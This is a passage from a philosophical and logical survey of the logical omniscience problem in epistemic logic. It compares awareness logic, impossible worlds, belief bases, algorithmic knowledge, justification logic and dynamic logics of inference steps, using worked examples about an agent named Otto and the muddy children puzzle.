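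If beliefs are information, two sentences that are true at the same worlds express the same belief. This undercuts some of the cases that critics of epistemic logic describe. Suppose Zoe believes p ∧ (p → q) but has not yet inferred q, that there is a bird in the yard. The sentence p ∧ (p → q) is true at exactly the worlds where p ∧ q is true, so on the information view she already believes q. The same reasoning makes every mathematical theorem trivial, since all theorems are true at every world. Defenders of the view have to explain what people gain from deduction and why they so often fail at it.

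In the blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz sets out how much of this defenders of the standard models can explain. A man walking about in a T-shirt may say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. He lacks information about the Fahrenheit scale, so his ignorance is really about words. But Schwarz does not think that all cases are like this. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain the mistake one move at a time without telling him anything new. He had the information all along but did not put it together, which Schwarz describes as a problem of access rather than ignorance.

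A common proposal, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is that people keep their information in separate fragments and bring them together by deduction. Schwarz finds this promising but too crude, because people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and still fail with seven or eight, and no fragmentation model he knows of accounts for that. He thinks an explanation requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information, which discussions of omniscience often ignore. Schwarz is sympathetic to the information view, but much like Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, he asks for an account of the process. Unlike them, he warns against assuming that agents store information as sentences.

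### Ideal reasoners and ideal gases

Many logicians instead defend omniscience by accepting that their models are about reasoning and treating the agents in them as ideal reasoners. They argue that we can study real reasoners as approximations to perfect ones, just as physicists learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Perlis reports this as the usual reply to complaints about limited time and memory. Some defenders expect faster computers to close the gap between real and ideal reasoners for practical purposes. Others expect the gap to remain but use the ideal to compare one robot with another. They regard contradictory beliefs as unusual and of little importance to everyday reasoning.

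Perlis doubts the analogy partly because, by 1994, builders of commonsense reasoning systems had borrowed so little from the formal work. His main argument is about what happens when an agent changes its mind. In the standard example, from Marvin Minsky, an agent that knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly. When it learns that Tweety is an ostrich, it withdraws the conclusion. In the standard model, the new fact becomes an axiom and the old conclusion is removed while inference is switched off.

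Perlis asks how the agent decides that the news about Tweety deserves to be an axiom. If we have seen Tweety fly and then hear that Tweety is an ostrich, we tend to trust our eyes, though we may also wonder whether the bird we saw was Tweety. Similarly, in his earlier examples, he accepts the meteorologist's temperature at once and rejects his son's claim about Clinton's height, but he could revise either belief. He would hardly be surprised to learn that the thermometer was broken, but learning that Clinton really was six feet eight would upset his sense of how things work. Very little of what we believe is fixed enough to serve as an axiom, and deciding what to trust can draw on almost anything we know. He therefore writes that "we must keep the engine running" even during an update.

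Perlis adds that every such revision begins with a contradiction between an old belief and new data, so contradictions are as common as changes of mind. An omniscient agent cannot resolve such a contradiction by reasoning, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. While the agent holds both the old belief and the new data, it believes every sentence and has no way to tell good information from bad.

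His other cases show the kind of reasoning that is lost. A personnel manager has orders from the boss never to hire high-school dropouts and interviews an excellent candidate with a PhD. The next day the manager learns that the candidate dropped out of high school and returned to education years later. Common sense suggests that the boss did not mean people like this, but the manager sees that the order's wording counts against the candidate and wants to check. Similarly, someone who believes that John is tall and then meets a short John may wonder whether there are two Johns.

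The trouble does not come only from communication, although these examples involve other people. Perlis describes a walker alone in the woods who passes a log with unusual wildflowers along one edge. Later she sees what seems to be the same log and decides that she has walked in a circle. Then she notices that the flowers look larger and concludes that it is a different log. As with the lock whose combination fails, she has to keep the doubtful belief in mind while she examines it.

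Perlis's reply seriously weakens the analogy with gases. A gas behaves more like an ideal gas as its pressure falls, but a reasoner with contradictory beliefs gets no closer to good judgement by drawing more of their consequences in ordinary logic. A faster computer would only reach the useless consequences sooner. An agent could avoid this problem if its beliefs were closed under a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Perlis mentions such logics, but most of them are designed to reason safely around a contradiction, and he wants the agent to notice it and resolve it.

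The reply does not affect the external definition of knowledge for machines. Whatever a component knows by that definition is true, so its knowledge never contains a contradiction to resolve. If its sensors can mislead it, it knows less, as the flood sensor does when a short circuit is possible. Fagin and colleagues also did not offer this kind of knowledge as an idealised picture of thinking, so it does not matter to them whether real thinkers come close to it.

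A defender of ideal reasoners can also repair the model. When the boy speaks, the agent can add "my son said that Clinton is six feet eight" to its axioms instead of "Clinton is six feet eight". The added sentence contradicts nothing. If the agent also ranks possible worlds by plausibility, it can settle on the most plausible worlds in which the boy said this, and in those he is exaggerating. The agent never believes a contradiction and needs no phase without inference, so Perlis's argument that inference must continue during revision doesn't count against a model of this kind.

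But the ranking has to cover every report the agent might receive, including one about a log with slightly larger flowers. Perlis grants that there may be formal principles for deciding what to trust, but says they would depend on our whole view of the world. In the repaired model, the modeller supplies all of that at the start. This may be acceptable for someone describing the walker from outside, but the walker herself has no finished ranking to consult. She has to work out on the spot whether flowers could have grown that much since she last passed.

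## Do logics of limited belief move the reasoning into the agent?

Logicians have devised many definitions of belief on which an agent does not believe every consequence of what it believes. One small case is enough to compare them. Otto's sister is visiting, and he holds three sentences:

- p: the last train has left.
- p → q: if the last train has left, my sister is staying the night.
- q → r: if my sister is staying the night, the spare bed needs sheets.

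Otto believes three sentences from which r follows by two uses of modus ponens. In a standard possible-worlds model, he believes r as soon as he believes the three sentences, because r is true at every world where they are all true.

### Weaker definitions of belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) uses possible worlds for implicit belief and "situations" for explicit belief. A situation can support a sentence, its negation, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation it leaves open supports that sentence. Otto might leave open a situation that supports p, ¬p and ¬q and leaves r undecided. In this logic p → q is short for "not p, or q", so the situation supports it by supporting ¬p. It likewise supports q → r by supporting ¬q. It therefore supports all three of Otto's sentences but neither q nor r. As long as Otto leaves this situation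 open, he believes q and r only implicitly.

That seems too weak. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert 2000) points out that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog. Many logics of explicit belief cannot predict this, and Otto's step from p to q is just as easy. Levesque's definition also gives Otto beliefs he has never formed. Every situation that supports p also supports "p, or the moon is made of cheese", so he explicitly believes that and infinitely many similar sentences.

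Kaplan and Schubert describe agents of this kind as perfect reasoners in a weak logic. Otto has all the conclusions of the weak logic at once, so the objection about who does the reasoning still applies. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* openly defends the method. It is about a service that answers queries from stored sentences. It examines which properties the service's whole set of beliefs must have, rather than which inferences the service must draw, so that questions about reasoning become "questions about the closure properties of belief".

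Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, introduced three logics. One extends Levesque's to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. Another, which became the best known, requires an agent to be aware of something before having beliefs about it. The full version of the paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that omniscience has several different sources. In awareness logic each agent has, at each world, a set of sentences it is aware of. With X for "explicitly knows" and A for "is aware of", the definition is:

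> Xφ if and only if Kφ and Aφ

The same definition works for belief. Otto implicitly believes r, so he explicitly believes it exactly when r is in his awareness set. *Awareness Logic* (Fernández-Fernández 2019) explains that the set is arbitrary and that the modeller chooses it. The modeller could put r in the set and leave q out, and Otto would then explicitly believe that the bed needs sheets without explicitly believing that his sister is staying.

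Economists usually restrict the choice by assuming that an agent is aware of a sentence if it is aware of every simple sentence that occurs in it. Otto is then aware of r because r occurs in q → r, and he believes it at once, together with every other consequence he can express with p, q and r. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) think this assumption works reasonably well for people who lack a concept, such as someone who cannot contemplate some possible outcomes of a military attack. The assumption does not help with Otto, who has all the concepts and may not have thought about the bed.

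Fernández-Fernández defends awareness logic by connecting it with internalism about justification. On the internalist view she adapts, a person is justified in a belief only if aware of what contributes to its justification. Fernández-Fernández counts a sentence as contributing if it belongs to a set that logically entails the belief. A strong version would require Otto to be aware of his three premises as well as of r. This rules out some strange awareness sets, but Otto could be aware of all four sentences without ever having derived r from the others, since logical consequence holds whether or not anyone has noticed it.

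*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) adds a third condition for explicit knowledge, alongside implicit knowledge and awareness. Otto might therefore be aware of r and know it implicitly but still not know it explicitly. The third condition comes from another relation between worlds, which the modeller also supplies. An agent that is aware of everything still knows explicitly whatever it knows implicitly.

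Fagin and Halpern's remaining logic treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. If p and p → q are in one of Otto's clusters and q → r is in another, he believes q but not r. The separation at least explains why he fails to infer r, much as the fragments do in Lewis's proposal. Within each cluster, though, Otto is still logically omniscient.

Another approach lets agents treat impossible worlds as possible. The modeller directly lists what is true at these worlds, without following the rules of logic. If Otto does not rule out a world where his three sentences are true and r is not, he does not believe r. Halpern and Pucella recommend the approach for cases like that of Alice, who does not know whether some large number is prime. She rules out neither a world where it is prime nor one where it is not, though one of the two worlds must be impossible. Halpern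 and Pucella argue that this captures her own view better than an awareness model, which they say one must read as the modeller's view.

They also suggest how the number of impossible worlds might shrink as Alice thinks. The modeller loosely describes a large collection of worlds and applies a test that removes the plainly impossible ones. A simple test might establish that 3 is prime, but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. A test with more resources removes more worlds. In Otto's case, a test that checked each world against modus ponens would remove every world where his premises are true and r is not. But the modeller decides how strong the test is at each stage, so the model contains the results of less and more thinking, and nothing that Otto does to get from one to the other.

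A theorem makes the modeller's role in these approaches clear. Halpern and Pucella, following Wansing and Fagin and colleagues, show that for any finite list of sentences, both awareness and impossible worlds can produce an agent who knows exactly the sentences on the list. With awareness, the modeller can have the agent leave no world open. Every sentence is then trivially true at all the worlds she leaves open, so she implicitly knows everything, including contradictions. If her awareness set is the list, she explicitly knows only the sentences on it. With impossible worlds, the modeller can have her leave open a single world where exactly the sentences on the list are true.

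Requiring an agent to leave at least one ordinary world open rules out some lists, such as contradictory ones. But the modeller can still add both q and r to Otto's three sentences, only one of them, or neither. Whether he believes r therefore depends on the modeller's choice. Halpern and Pucella accept that anyone who uses such a model must explain where the awareness set or the impossible worlds come from.

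Sometimes the explanation does not matter. Suppose Alice wants to know how likely it is that an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice does not know what method Eve uses and may not care. Halpern and Pucella suggest an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message's content at some worlds and not at others. This is enough for Alice's purpose, and she lacks the information needed for a full account of Eve's reasoning.

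### Stored sentences and rules

*A Deductive Model of Belief* (Konolige 1983) starts from sentences instead of worlds. An agent has a set of base beliefs and a set of inference rules, and it believes everything that can be derived from the base with those rules. If Otto's rules include modus ponens, he believes q and r. If he has no rules, he believes only the three sentences in his base.

The model explains Otto's belief better than an awareness set does, because r depends on q and q on p. But nothing in the model makes Otto go through the derivation in order. He has believed r for as long as he has had the base and the rules. A modeller cannot use ordinary modus ponens to give him q today and r tomorrow, since any set that contains q and q → r and is closed under the rule also contains r.

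Kaplan and Schubert add that the model handles learning poorly because it can represent it only as an addition to the base. Suppose Otto hears that his sister has booked a hotel and is not staying after all. His base then contains p, p → q and ¬q, which cannot all be true, and the model gives him no way to choose which to drop. They also object that the base may be infinite, since no agent can store infinitely many facts in a finite time.

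In their own model, each agent has a "belief machine" with two functions. TELL takes the machine's current state and a new sentence and returns the next state. ASK takes a state and a sentence and returns yes or no. An agent believes a sentence if ASK would return yes for it. When Otto learns that his sister is not staying, TELL can move his machine to a state in which ASK no longer returns yes for p → q. Unlike Konolige's model, this one therefore has a rule for moving from one state to the next.

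Kaplan and Schubert intend the machine to cover only inferences that take no conscious effort. Most people who can tell whether twelve is prime will say they have known the answer for a long time, even if they have never considered the question. If they are asked whether 97 is prime, they have to work it out, and they say that they know it now. On this account, they work it out with faculties outside the belief machine and then TELL the machine the result. So if Otto needs a moment's thought to reach r, the model leaves out that thought.

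The logician Emiliano Lorini developed an approach that strictly separates stored beliefs from derived ones. An agent explicitly believes exactly the sentences in its belief base, and implicitly believes whatever is true in every world that agrees with the base. The modeler doesn't have to specify a relation between worlds, because the base determines which worlds the agent considers possible. Otto implicitly believes r from the start, but he does not explicitly believe it until r itself enters his base.

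In the same framework, Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (2022) computes awareness from the belief base too, so the modeller no longer chooses an awareness set. It also adds an operation by which an agent privately expands its base. We can use this to add r to Otto's base and describe what he believes afterwards. But someone has to specify the expansion, and they can add r whether or not Otto holds premises that support it. Logics that treat inference itself as an action are meant to connect the added belief to its premises. Recent work such as *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025), on beliefs that come in degrees and are spread across a group, still draws on Lorini's papers.

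### Knowledge as an algorithm's answer

In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Vardi, who were among the leading defenders of externally ascribed knowledge, changed the definition in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. They still consider the external definition useful for analysing systems. But an agent can act only on what it knows explicitly, so it must be able to compute that knowledge, and a model of the agent must include the means of computing it.

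They give an example from computer networks. A designer writes that a sender should stop repeating a message once it knows that the receiver has it. Before any acknowledgement arrives, a third computer sends the sender a message that it could not have sent unless the receiver already had the original. By the external definition, the sender now knows that the receiver has the original, so it should stop. In practice it keeps sending, because it only checks whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The designer meant "knows" to refer to the result of that check. For the same reason, a machine cannot run a program whose instructions depend on external knowledge until someone replaces each mention of knowledge with a test that the machine can perform.

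In the new model, an agent's local state is a pair (A, d), where A is an algorithm and d is the rest of the state, called the local data. When the algorithm receives a sentence φ and the data, it answers "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means that the agent knows φ. "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from φ being false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. Algorithmic knowledge, written X, then has a short definition:

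> Xφ if and only if A(φ, d) = "Yes"

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. Either an agent knows φ or it does not, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always say Yes" and "always say No", gives the right answer. Any agent could run both, but an agent that doesn't know which to trust can't find out whether it knows φ. Halpern and colleagues therefore conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it.

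Separating algorithm from data also distinguishes two kinds of skill. An expert blackjack player may remember cards from earlier rounds, which gives her better data than a beginner has. She may also have a better method for deciding whether to draw another card. In cryptography, someone who wants to keep a message secret often knows exactly what data an eavesdropper has and worries only about the eavesdropper's algorithm.

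The model can yield different verdicts on Otto from the same data. In each row below, the data are his three sentences.

| Otto's algorithm | Answer on q | Answer on r |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the sentence in the data; if it is not there, answer "?" | ? | ? |
| Do the same, but first add what one round of modus ponens gives | Yes | ? |
| Do the same, but first apply modus ponens until nothing new appears | Yes | Yes |
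| Always answer "Yes" | Yes | Yes |

Always answering "Yes" is a poor method, since Otto would also say "Yes" to ¬p. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the sentence and "No" only when the agent does not. We assume that Otto's data are always true, so he implicitly knows r. A sound algorithm may then answer "Yes" or "?" to r, but never "No". The first three algorithms in the table are sound, but so is a useless one that answers "?" to everything.

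A complete algorithm never answers "?". If Otto's algorithm is both sound and complete, it answers "Yes" to r and everything else he implicitly knows, so X becomes the same as K and he is omniscient again. Most applications need much less. If the only test in Otto's program is "if you know that the spare bed needs sheets, fetch some", he needs a definite answer only about r, and only in the states where the program runs the test. Halpern and colleagues associate soundness with rationality and completeness with expertise. Without restrictions on the algorithm, X has no interesting laws.

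They can also turn some of the older logics into algorithms. In Konolige's model, the base becomes the data and the rules determine the algorithm, provided that there is a procedure that always finishes. In Levesque's case, the gain is speed. Every known method for checking whether one sentence of ordinary propositional logic follows from another can take impractically long. But Levesque's weaker relation can be checked in polynomial time for sentences written as conjunctions of disjunctions, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sentences' length. An algorithm can therefore carry out that check and answer "Yes" if it succeeds and "?" otherwise. The algorithm is sound but incomplete, and in Otto's case it answers "?" to r.

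This largely meets the critics' complaint, since the agent now contains a process that could be responsible for its answer. But the definition specifies only what the algorithm outputs for a given sentence and given data, and does not require anyone to have asked the question. With the third algorithm in the table, Otto algorithmically knows r even if he has not thought about the spare bed all day. And if he does run the algorithm, the definition does not add r to his data. A modeller can let the data change over time, but has to specify how. Kaplan and Schubert make the related complaint that the model has nothing like their TELL function to explain how an agent comes to be in a particular state.

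Halpern and colleagues note that, on their definition, an algorithm seems to finish within one round, however long it runs. They explain that the model involves two notions of time. A round is a unit chosen for convenience, for example long enough for a computer to send a message to every other computer, while running time counts the instructions a machine executes. They say the modeller should choose rounds long enough for the algorithms to finish, and should split a longer algorithm over several successive states. They add that step-logic is a special case of their framework.

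Splitting the algorithm across rounds puts the agent's computation into the model's own time, but the definition doesn't require splitting it. Suppose Dudley's algorithm needs an hour to find a way to save Nell, and the train is ten minutes away. If a careless modeller uses one-minute rounds and leaves the algorithm whole, then in the model Dudley knows how to save Nell nine minutes before the train arrives. Nothing in the logic reveals the mistake, because running time appears only in the modeller's estimate of what fits into a round.

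In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella develops a version in which the algorithm searches for a derivation. A state contains a finite set of observations, and the agent explicitly knows whatever it can derive from them with its rules. This gives Konolige's base beliefs a source, since the agent can get them by examining its own state. The observations are simple sentences, so Otto's two conditionals have to become rules for inferring q from p and r from q. Once he observes that the last train has left, he explicitly knows that the bed needs sheets.

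Pucella's main example has the same two-step structure. An eavesdropper has intercepted an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, but that key is also encrypted. The message is contained in what she has intercepted, so she implicitly knows that she has it. She does not know this explicitly, because her rules let her decrypt something only if she has the right key. Then she intercepts the key that decrypts the message's key. She can now derive that she has the message's key, and from this that she has the message.

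But a state in Pucella's model is only a "snapshot", and the model doesn't order states in time. The eavesdropper explicitly knows that she has the message in the same state in which she has the last key. Pucella also shows how to translate every rule into an axiom about X. Otto's first rule, for getting from p to q, becomes Xp → Xq in the logic, which is a condition on what Otto knows in a single state.

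### A name for every proof

Justification logic, which grew out of work by Sergei Artemov in the 1990s, makes an agent's reasons part of the language. It replaces K with terms that stand for reasons or proofs, so that t:φ means "t is a justification for φ". Its central principle is the application axiom:

> s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ)

If s justifies a conditional and t justifies its first part, then the combination s·t justifies its second part. Suppose Otto has reason x for p, reason y for p → q and reason z for q → r. By the axiom, y·x justifies q, and by the axiom again, z·(y·x) justifies r. In an ordinary epistemic logic we could write only Kr, but this term also shows which premises Otto's conclusion rests on and in what order they combine. If he had instead seen a bare mattress, he would have a different reason for r, and so a different term.

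The logic also has a theorem that gives every derivation a matching term. Suppose ψ is derivable from φ₁, …, φₙ, and let x₁, …, xₙ be reasons for these premises. Then there is a term t, built from x₁, …, xₙ and some constants, such that t:ψ follows from x₁:φ₁, …, xₙ:φₙ. In outline, the proof goes through the derivation line by line. A premise gets its own x. An axiom of logic gets a constant, provided the system supplies one for each axiom. When a line comes from two earlier lines by modus ponens, it gets the combination of their terms.

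Logicians call this result internalization. It adds a name for each derivation to the language, which is less than the critics asked for. Someone can name a number by writing "4,783 × 9,161" without multiplying anything. Similarly, the term z·(y·x) exists as soon as x, y and z do. The application axiom is an implication that holds at a single world, and it does not require Otto ever to have put y and x together. If we count him as believing whatever he has some justification for, he believes every consequence of his premises.

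The terms can still help a modeller limit what Otto believes. A conclusion that can only be reached by a long derivation has a long term, so the modeller could count only justifications below a certain length. With a limit of one combination, Otto would believe q but not r. This gives a more principled reason for the result than an awareness set does. But the modeller's limit again determines what Otto believes, and he does not come to believe r later by continuing to think.

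### Scores on the four demands

The table compares each formalism with the demands of state, cause, time and self-reference. "Listed" means the formalism allows the feature if the modeller writes it in.

| Formalism | State | Cause | Time | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque's explicit belief | no | no | no | no |
| Awareness | listed | no | no | listed |
| Impossible worlds | listed | no | no | listed |
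| Konolige's deduction model | base only | partly | no | beliefs only |
| Belief bases | yes | no | no | listed |
| Algorithmic knowledge | yes | partly | if split into rounds | yes, without times |
| Pucella's version | yes | partly | no | beliefs only |
| Justification logic | no | partly | no | mostly beliefs |

The easiest requirement to meet is that the agent's state be finite. Belief bases meet it when the base is finite, and algorithmic knowledge meets it when the agent's data are finite. Both separate what the agent stores from what follows from it. Konolige's agents may also have a finite base, but with ordinary inference rules they usually believe infinitely many sentences.

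The logics marked "partly" under cause fall short in different ways. Konolige and Pucella give the agent rules but attribute to it everything the rules can derive. Justification logic records how a conclusion depends on its premises. An algorithm can produce an answer, but the definition does not make that answer part of the agent's next state. A modeller could add this by splitting the algorithm over successive states and storing the intermediate results, which would satisfy the demands of both cause and time.

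Self-reference is harder, especially where an agent has to recognise its own ignorance. Konolige's thesis report, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, includes a theory of introspection, but Kaplan and Schubert argue that an agent in the deduction model cannot have negative introspection. The premises of a deduction rule are beliefs the agent has, so the absence of a belief cannot be a premise. Pucella's agents face a similar difficulty. A rule can let them derive "I explicitly know φ" from any φ they explicitly know, but new observations never remove a conclusion. If Otto could derive "I don't know r" from what he has observed so far, he would still derive it after an observation that led him to r.

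Awareness logics have a different problem, which Halpern and Rêgo (2006) point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*. In the standard versions, an agent can know that it is unaware of some fact only if there is a particular fact that it knows it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo add quantifiers to the language, so that an agent can know that it is unaware of some fact without having a particular one in mind.

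An algorithm can do better with Moore's example of the man who reasons that he would know it if he had a brother. Given a query of the form "I don't know that φ", the man's algorithm can run itself on φ and answer "Yes" if the result is anything other than "Yes". Kaplan and Schubert describe a belief machine that queries itself in this way. The man's answer can be correct at the moment it describes, and because he works it out only when asked, he doesn't have to store a sentence for each of the infinitely many things he does not know. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had argued that an agent's knowledge of its beliefs must come a step later, but their argument concerned agents that record such knowledge among their beliefs.

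The self-query tells the man only about his present state. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, note that the logic does not distinguish "No" from "?", since Xφ is false in both cases. So when he truthfully reports that he doesn't know whether he has a brother, he may have worked out that he doesn't know, or he may have failed to compute an answer. To conclude that he has been trying too long and should give up, he would also need a record of when he started and an algorithm that uses it. The framework allows both, but an agent without them still counts as having algorithmic knowledge.

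## Do logics with explicit inference steps answer the objection?

Otto believes that the last train has left (p), that if it has, his sister is staying (p → q), and that if she is staying, the spare bed needs sheets (q → r). In most logics of limited belief, the modeller decides whether Otto also believes the conclusion r, and nothing Otto does produces that belief. Several groups of logicians have instead built models in which drawing a conclusion is an event. Otto does not believe q before the event but believes it afterwards, and formulas can describe the change.

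### Knowing after some thought

Duc (1997), in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, argued against simply weakening the closure principle. However weak the principle is, some real agent will fall short of it, since nobody thinks in one fixed pattern all the time. Yet with each weakening, fewer conclusions follow about what agents know. Duc described this as a dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) still presents the task as finding the right balance between idealisation and the agents' logical capabilities. Duc's solution was to give up closure and describe what agents can come to know by thinking. The closure axiom becomes:

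> If Kp and K(p → q), then ⟨F⟩Kq.

The symbol ⟨F⟩ means "after some course of thought", where a course of thought is a finite series of one or more reasoning steps. The symbol [F] means "after every course of thought". Duc uses [F] to state that agents do not forget: if Kp, then [F]Kp. This principle holds only for sentences that stay true as time passes and the agent reasons, which excludes "it is now 3 pm" and "I do not know that p".

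Suppose Otto's three sentences are true and he knows them. The new principle implies that some course of thought leads him to know q. He still knows q → r at that point, because he does not forget, so the principle implies that a further course of thought leads him to know r. The two together form one longer course of thought, so ⟨F⟩Kr is true. Duc proves that an agent who knows some fact about the world can in this way come to know any of its consequences in propositional logic, and any tautology, even though she may not know any logical truths at a given moment.

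The formulas ⟨F⟩Kq and ⟨F⟩Kr have the same form, although r takes twice as many steps to deduce. Neither specifies which rules Otto uses, how long he takes or whether he ever starts. If Dudley can deduce how to rescue Nell, the formula is the same whether he needs a second or a year. Duc considered a more detailed version with a separate action for each rule, but dropped it, partly because the choice of basic rules seemed arbitrary and partly because we usually care only about the result. Much of the later work brings those details back.

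Duc also met the difficulty about self-knowledge that had led Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis to their one-step delay. An agent who does not know p may come to know it while she is checking whether she does, so Duc rejects the principle that she ends up knowing that she does not know p. A version with times, on which she knows at t + 1 that she did not know p at t, would be "absolutely reasonable", but Duc does not develop it. ⟨F⟩ also cannot appear inside K in this logic, so we can write that Otto will know r after some thought, but not that he knows this.

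### Why easy inferences cannot come free

Otto would say "yes" at once if someone asked him whether his sister was staying. Even so, Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that we cannot credit him with q already and require thinking only for harder conclusions. They call a consequence trivial if the agent can reach it from her beliefs in at most n applications of her inference rules, where n measures her resources.

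Let n be 1, so that a trivial consequence is one that takes a single inference step, and suppose that Otto believes every trivial consequence of his beliefs. If he believes p, p → q and q → r, then he believes q, which puts r one step away, so he believes r too. He likewise believes anything he can reach by a chain of single steps, however long. If his rules are complete for propositional logic, he is therefore logically omniscient with respect to it.

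The same thing happened with Konolige's rules, but this argument applies to any model of belief, with or without worlds. Lowering n does not help, because Otto could not reason at all if n were any lower. So an agent who is not omniscient must fail to believe something that follows trivially from what he believes.

The philosopher Mark Jago accepts this conclusion but finds such oversights bizarre, and proposes that an agent never determinately has a particular one. Bjerring and Skipper reply with an agent much like Otto. It believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. The one trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so it has determinately overlooked p₂.

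Bjerring and Skipper's own remedy is to treat competence as an ability. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, had already blamed many earlier failures on not properly separating knowledge from reasoning. Bjerring and Skipper write ⟨n⟩Bφ for "the agent believes φ after some n steps of reasoning", an idea partly inspired by step-logic. They prove that if φ follows from the agent's beliefs within n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bφ is true. For Otto, ⟨1⟩Bq and ⟨2⟩Br are true, but ⟨1⟩Br is false. The steps add up, so someone who can reach p in one step and p → q in two can reach q in four, with modus ponens as the fourth.

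On this account, a question prompts the agent to make the inference that answers it, so the order of questions can affect the answers. Suppose Otto can take one step before each answer. If someone asks him about the sheets first, he cannot say whether the bed needs them. If someone asks about his sister first and the sheets second, he says "yes" both times, because answering the first question leaves him believing q. No fixed set of beliefs could produce this difference.

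In Bjerring and Skipper's logic, however, the steps start from what is true at each world the agent leaves open, not from the agent's beliefs. These worlds can be impossible, and ⟨n⟩Bφ is true if φ follows within n steps at every one of them. Suppose Otto leaves open only two worlds. The only sentences true at the first are "the last train has left" and "if the last train has left, my sister is staying". The only sentences true at the second are "the roads are flooded" and "if the roads are flooded, my sister is staying". No sentence is true at both worlds, so he believes none of the four. But "my sister is staying" (q) follows in one step at each world, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true. Otto can therefore reach a conclusion without believing any of the premises. This resembles reasoning by cases, except that he does not believe that at least one of the cases holds.

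Bjerring and Skipper also define an operator for what an agent believes after *any* n steps, but it adds nothing to B. The agent might spend all her steps rederiving what she already believes, so only her present beliefs are guaranteed at the end. Their logic can express that Otto is able to reach r, but not that he is bound to reach it.

### Rules that fire one at a time

Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* applies rules directly to an agent's beliefs. The agents are programs with a working memory of simple facts and a list of rules that specify which fact to add when certain others are present. In each cycle, the program finds the rules whose conditions are all in memory and whose conclusion is not, picks one, and "fires" it, which adds its conclusion to memory.

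In Jago's models, a state is a set of sentences, and the agent moves from one state to the next by firing one rule. The formula ◇φ means that φ holds after some choice of the next rule, and □φ means that it holds after every choice. If Otto is such a program, only his first rule can fire at the start, and only his second after that. So □Bq and □□Br are true, while Br and ◇Br are false. He holds three sentences, then four, then five. Unlike Bjerring and Skipper's agent, he cannot waste a step, since a rule fires only if it adds a new sentence.

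Jago's example is a program for an online shop that sells an iBook and sunglasses. One rule makes customers premium if they have spent more than 1,000, and another gives premium customers a 10 per cent discount on each product. Jones has spent enough. In the first cycle, the program makes Jones a premium customer. In the second, it adds a discount on one of the two products, and in the third it adds the discount on the other. The program may therefore add the iBook discount in the second cycle, and will have added it by the end of the third.

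Some logicians, including Fagin and Halpern, have complained that models built from sentences only represent knowledge and give little insight into it. Jago replies with general results about such models. For example, if the program makes different choices on two runs, it can always continue both so that they end with the same beliefs. A drawback of this simple model is that the program never gives up a belief, even when its beliefs contradict each other.

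### Inference as an update with a price

Dynamic epistemic logic represents a change in what agents know by changing the model, as when the king's announcement removes the world BBB. An announcement brings information from outside, which Johan van Benthem contrasts with "internal elucidation". Several logicians have introduced updates that represent internal elucidation too. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2019) mentions Fernando Velázquez-Quesada's systems, in which deduction adds to the information an agent explicitly holds.

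Philippe Balbiani, David Fernández-Duque and Emiliano Lorini developed a logic for agents that can make inferences one step at a time. As Pitoni (2020) explains in *Logical Agents*, these agents keep explicit beliefs in a working memory and background knowledge in a long-term memory. The formulas name individual mental operations of perception or inference. Otto might see the empty platform and form the belief p, then use p → q from his long-term memory to form the belief q. The logic has no notion of time, so Pitoni adds a function that records when the agent formed each belief.

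In *The effort of reasoning*, Smets and Solaki (2018) specify how much of an agent's limited capacity, for example units of time and memory, each inference rule uses. Experiments suggest that people find modus ponens easier than modus tollens (inferring "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q"), so it seems wrong to count every rule as one step. In their logic, the formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ is true after the agent applies rule ρ. For it to be true, she must have the rule and enough capacity to apply it, and φ must be true in the updated model. The update adds the rule's conclusion at each impossible world where its premises hold, and subtracts the amount the rule uses from her capacity.

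Their example is the muddy children puzzle with two children, here called Ada and Ben, who both have mud on their foreheads. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either child knows if their own forehead is muddy. Ben says no. Ada knows that if she were clean, Ben would have said yes, because he would have seen that he must be the muddy one. She needs two steps to conclude that she is muddy. Transposition, which swaps and negates the two parts of a conditional, gives her "if Ben said no, I am muddy". Modus ponens then gives her "I am muddy".

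In Smets and Solaki's example, transposition takes 5 units of time and 2 of memory, and modus ponens takes 2 of each. The agent, Ada, starts with 5 units of time and 7 of memory.

| Stage | Time left | Memory left | What Ada has worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 7 | nothing yet |
| After transposition | 0 | 5 | if Ben said no, I am muddy |
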